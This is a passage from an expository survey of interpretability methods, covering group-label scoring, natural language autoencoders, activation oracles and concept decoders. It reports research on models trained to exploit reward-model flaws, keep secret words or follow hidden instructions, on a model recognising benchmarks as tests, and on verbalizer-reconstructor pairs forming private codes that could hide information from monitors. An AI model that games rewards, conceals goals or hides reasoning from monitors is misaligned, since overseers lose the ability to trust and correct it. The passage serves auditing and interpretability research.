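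### What a group's score measures

Group labels are scored with the tests used for single features, and most of the tests' weaknesses remain. In Patel and colleagues' main test, a scorer reads the description of a supernode and picks the one feature label out of ten that belongs to it. Their method's groups scored 81% to 83% when they were about as large as human-made groups, which scored 67%. But the method groups features by how similar their labels are, which is also what the test measures. People may group features with different labels because the features do the same job, as with the "synergy" feature in the Michael Jordan graph, and this test would give such groups a lower score. When the scorer had to pick out activating texts instead, both kinds of group scored about 82%.

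The nine wrong answers are also easy to rule out. They come from features that the method left out of every group, so a scorer never has to tell "say Austin" from "say a capital". The main score rose to 93% when the method sorted all the features in the graph, perhaps because the features it still left out were mostly irrelevant.

On 20 addition graphs, the supernodes scored 87%, although hardly any of them named a step in the addition. A group such as "digits" is coherent without naming a step. Patel and colleagues conclude that the score measures whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals the structure of the computation.

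ADAG's scores have a different weakness, because its explainer and scorer work with a group's average profile. If half the neurons in a group respond to "Dallas" and half to "capital", the average profile marks both words. A description that mentions both could score well without fitting any individual neuron. The clustering should prevent extreme cases, but its low silhouette score suggests some groups are mixed.

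Interventions test labels more directly, but some give stronger evidence than others. In three of the four domains that Birardi and Paulo studied, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labeled ones did, so a drop in the original answer's probability is weak evidence for a label. Getting the model to give a specific different answer is much stronger evidence, because random features almost never did that.

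A label that passes may still apply only to one kind of prompt. "Starts with D" suits the "digital" features when the model is writing an acronym, but it would be a strange entry for them in a public database. Ameisen and colleagues looked for links that hold across all prompts by calculating, from the weights alone, how strongly each feature feeds into another. Many of the strongest links were between features that never fire together, so they have no effect in practice. To filter these out, the researchers multiplied each weight by how active the two features are together:

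$$V'_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}.$$

Here $V_{ij}$ is the weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$, and $a_i$ and $a_j$ are their activations. After the correction, many more of the top links made sense for a feature that promotes the names of games. But the correction can make a link look important when its weight is tiny, and it leaves out connections that pass through attention.

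None of the label scores tests these links, whether for one prompt or for many. A scorer could read the supernode labels for the Dallas prompt and predict which groups will weaken when "Dallas" is suppressed. These predictions could be checked against the experiments by Lindsey and colleagues, who found that "Texas" weakens and "say a capital" does not. The same test on addition would give low scores to labels like "digits" and "plus sign", because a scorer couldn't predict from them that suppressing a 6 turns 95 into 98.

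## Describing whole activations in text

Circuit methods still begin with a list of features or neurons. A language model can instead learn to describe an entire activation in ordinary sentences. These sentences can express things that a list of features leaves out, such as who did what to whom, but it is hard to check whether they are true.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of the model they wanted to study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. Together they form a natural language autoencoder (NLA), and training lowers the error

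$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{AV}(\mathbf{h})}\big[\,\|\mathbf{h}-\mathrm{AR}(z)\|_2^2\,\big],$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation, rescaled to length 1, $z$ is a description sampled from the verbalizer AV, and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to small errors.

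This objective doesn't require readable English, and some early runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned both models on text written by Claude Opus 4.5, which had read the passage before each activation and guessed what a language model would be attending to at that point. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to its fine-tuned version.

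They measure reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{h}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}\|_2^2},$$

which is 0 for a reconstructor that always outputs the average activation $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ and 1 for a perfect one. The initial fine-tuning gave 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. Each description is also about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a long transcript is impractical.

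In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, edited related words to match, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model switched to rhymes with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, so this part of the description corresponded to something that affects the output. But the same description also quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, which is not in the prompt.

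### Finding a hidden motive

The researchers also tested whether NLAs help with an audit. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the models that grade answers during training. This version of Haiku adds chocolate to recipes, for example, because it has learned that reward models give this high scores. An AI agent had to find the common cause of dozens of such behaviors.

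According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the model's training data, compared with less than 3% for agents without an NLA, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs trained on the same kind of general text as the NLA did not reliably help. They had features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting reward models.

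This is an advantage over a list of labels, with some qualifications. The NLA started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained the information the NLA was supposed to reveal. Descriptions from an NLA for a later layer mentioned individual habits but not their common cause. Agents that could search the model's pretraining data also did well without an NLA.

### Useful descriptions, false details

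Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that descriptions contain many false statements about the text the model is reading. Statements about the text's general theme are right more often than specific ones. For example, a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a particular source that the passage doesn't mention.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. One judge model was given only the description and had to either answer questions about the original text or pick its true continuation from ten candidates. Another judge compared the description's claims with the text.

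| Model | Questions answered correctly | Continuation picked correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A description can be mostly false and still useful, because a false detail can convey something true about the text. Mentioning a made-up Korean king, for example, indicates to both the reader and the reconstructor that the text is about Korean history. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the rate rose as reconstruction improved.

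### What the reconstruction score rewards

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, not that the description is true. Several experiments support this argument.

Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, initialized an NLA for Qwen2.5 7B with entirely implausible statements. A judge still found 99.3% of its statements implausible after training, yet it reconstructed activations nearly as well as a normally trained NLA (an FVE of 0.68 compared with 0.70).

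Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the released reconstructor for the same model to turn candidate descriptions into vectors, then chose the description whose vector was closest to the real activation. The verbalizer's own description gave a closer vector than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Compared with versions of itself that had one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", it was closer only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points, where chance is 50%.

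This is because the reconstructed vector is already about 22 degrees from the real one, and making one claim false adds only 0.06 degrees on average. For vectors of length 1, the squared error at an angle $\theta$ is $2-2\cos\theta$, so the false claim raises it by only about half a percent. A light paraphrase that keeps every claim adds 1.78 degrees. Training on this score therefore penalizes rewording a true description more than making one of its claims false.

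However, Denamganaï had to assume that the verbalizer's original description was true, and Lek and colleagues' figure of 92.6% for this model makes that doubtful. If the description was false, replacing it with another false claim should not change the result of a good test.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, avoids this assumption by testing only whether the reconstruction depends on a claim, regardless of whether the claim is true. For the released Qwen NLA, changing a specific claim made the reconstruction noticeably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The test misses many real dependencies, so 2% is a lower bound. But reconstruction held up under paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it relies on the gist. Simple classifiers also recovered specific facts from the activations much less accurately than the general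 topic, so some invented details may fill in information that the activation doesn't contain.

The two models could also develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this, since paraphrasing a description or translating it into French hardly affected reconstruction. However, Dingeto found such codes in small artificial settings, where reconstruction depended on false wording that a separately trained reconstructor could not use.

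### Answering questions about an activation

An NLA describes activations without being given a specific question, so it may leave out what a researcher wants to know. *Activation oracles* are models that answer specific questions about one or more activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained them on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after the activations.

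The researchers tested the oracles on models that others had fine-tuned to keep secrets. Some of these models give hints about a secret word but never state it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. On models that follow a hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method scored 52%. In another test, the model had learned facts about fictional people, and the prompt contained only a name. Oracles for three open models correctly answered questions about the person, such as what their favorite food was, about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained model.

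These tests matter because a model trained on nearby words might answer by reconstructing the input text and guessing from it. If the text doesn't mention the favorite food, the model has to get the answer from something else. The secret words are weaker evidence because the model could guess them from the hints. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) raises the same concern about NLAs. In its tests, NLAs for four models also worked on versions of those models fine-tuned to conceal a word, and the NLAs' descriptions included the word at 14% to 27% of token positions.

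Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrong and don't express uncertainty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained similar oracles and found that simple rewording could change the oracles' scores by 10 points. A question can also suggest its own answer, so the team gives more weight, for instance, to an unprompted mention of Russian than to a "yes" when someone asks about Russian.

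### Tracing a claim to part of an activation

Anyone can trace where an SAE feature's reading comes from by repeating the encoder's calculation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which part of an activation led to a given statement, and that the verbalizer may infer things the activation doesn't contain. Editing a claim and running both versions through the reconstructor produces a direction, as in the rabbit example. Steering with that direction can show that it affects the output, but not that the verbalizer based the claim on it.

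The reconstructor also can't simply translate a phrase into the matching SAE direction. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on Neuronpedia's blog, Lin and Chanin (2026) informally tested this by giving the reconstructor feature labels, and the resulting vectors almost always matched the features' directions poorly. Giving the verbalizer a feature's direction worked better and sometimes produced a reasonable label.

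A predictive concept decoder answers questions about an activation from a list of learned features, called concepts. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder that keeps only the 16 strongest of 32,768 concepts at each token, and a decoder that receives only those concepts. They first trained the two together to predict the next words of web text from Llama 3.1 8B's activations, then trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama has assumed about a user.

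Every answer therefore depends on a short list of concepts, each with an ordinary label. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label mentioning legal contexts and responsibility. This supports the decoder's answer, but the label begins with "tokens like '.'", so the concept may be active on many texts unrelated to the law. A stronger test would remove the concept and ask the question again.

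The short list can also lose information. When a prompt disguised a harmful request as part of a dream, the decoder correctly identified what Llama was about to do 50% of the time, while other methods did so less than 30% of the time. With a more complicated disguise, removing the 16-concept limit more than tripled the decoder's success rate. The version without the limit was also best at revealing that Llama had used a secret hint, but its answers can't be traced to a list of concepts.

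### Relations and shapes

A description can easily state that a duck is sitting on a capybara, but none of these studies uses swapped roles to test whether an NLA would get this right.

Lek and colleagues come closest to testing whether descriptions capture relations. They illustrate their test with "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", where a reader can tell who lent the book only if the description includes the roles. The test itself used 658 pairs of similarly worded texts, each with a question whose answer differs between the two texts. After training, a judge gave the correct answer roughly 3 to 11 times as much probability with the right description as with the other text's. This shows that descriptions contain more than the topic, but the pairs also cover sentiment, tense and much else, so the result doesn't isolate relations. Most of the difference also came from the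 wrong description misleading the judge rather than the right one helping.

These tests also don't show that any method can recover the shape of a concept, such as the circle formed by the weekdays. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs currently give no insight into the geometry of representations, because each description covers a single point.

Lek and colleagues also show that the training objective can fail to reward partial information about a shape. If a description fits several possible activations of length 1, the lowest average error that any reconstructor can reach is

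$$2-2\|\boldsymbol{\mu}(z)\|,$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}(z)$ is the average of those activations. Suppose the seven days lie evenly around a circle centered on zero. "Monday" leaves one possible point and allows an error of 0. "A day of the week" leaves seven points whose average is zero, so the error is 2. If the activations as a whole also average to zero, a blank description would do equally well.

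Their alternative, Flow-NLA, has the reconstructor use the description to remove noise from a corrupted copy of the activation. This can reward a description for ruling out some possibilities even when the average of the remaining ones stays the same. Flow-NLA also reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims, from 77.8% to 60.8% for Gemma 3 12B, while the descriptions remained about as useful. Lek and colleagues did not test whether Flow-NLA recovers shapes. One could test this by giving a reconstructor descriptions that differ only in the day and checking whether its outputs form a circle in calendar order.

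### Catching an invented claim

Because a feature fires on many texts, researchers have many chances to catch a wrong label. They have no new examples on which to test a description of one activation, because it applies only to a single moment.

Claims about the input are easy to check against the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims are more likely to be true when they recur in the descriptions of neighboring tokens. On average, deleting true claims hurts reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference is too noisy to show whether a single claim is true.

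Claims about a model's reasoning can't be checked against a text. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer to a sum, 491, although a rigged tool had returned 492. Descriptions of its activations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool. The researchers confirmed this with an attribution graph of labeled features, in which features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool ran.

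Researchers can also test a claim by changing something that should affect it. Anthropic reports that descriptions suggested Opus 4.6 recognized 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark as tests, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations. The researchers made test prompts more realistic and, separately, steered the model away from representing a test. Both changes generally made the descriptions mention testing less often, as expected if they track something real. This supports using descriptions to compare conditions, but it can't confirm any single description.

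Dingeto proposes training the model under study so that simple classifiers can read chosen facts from its activations. In a small model trained this way, a true claim about those facts scored higher than a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the training. The classifiers still detected false claims after an adversary edited descriptions to fool the reconstructor. But the classifiers cover only facts chosen in advance, whereas the main attraction of an NLA is that its descriptions can include things nobody thought to look for.
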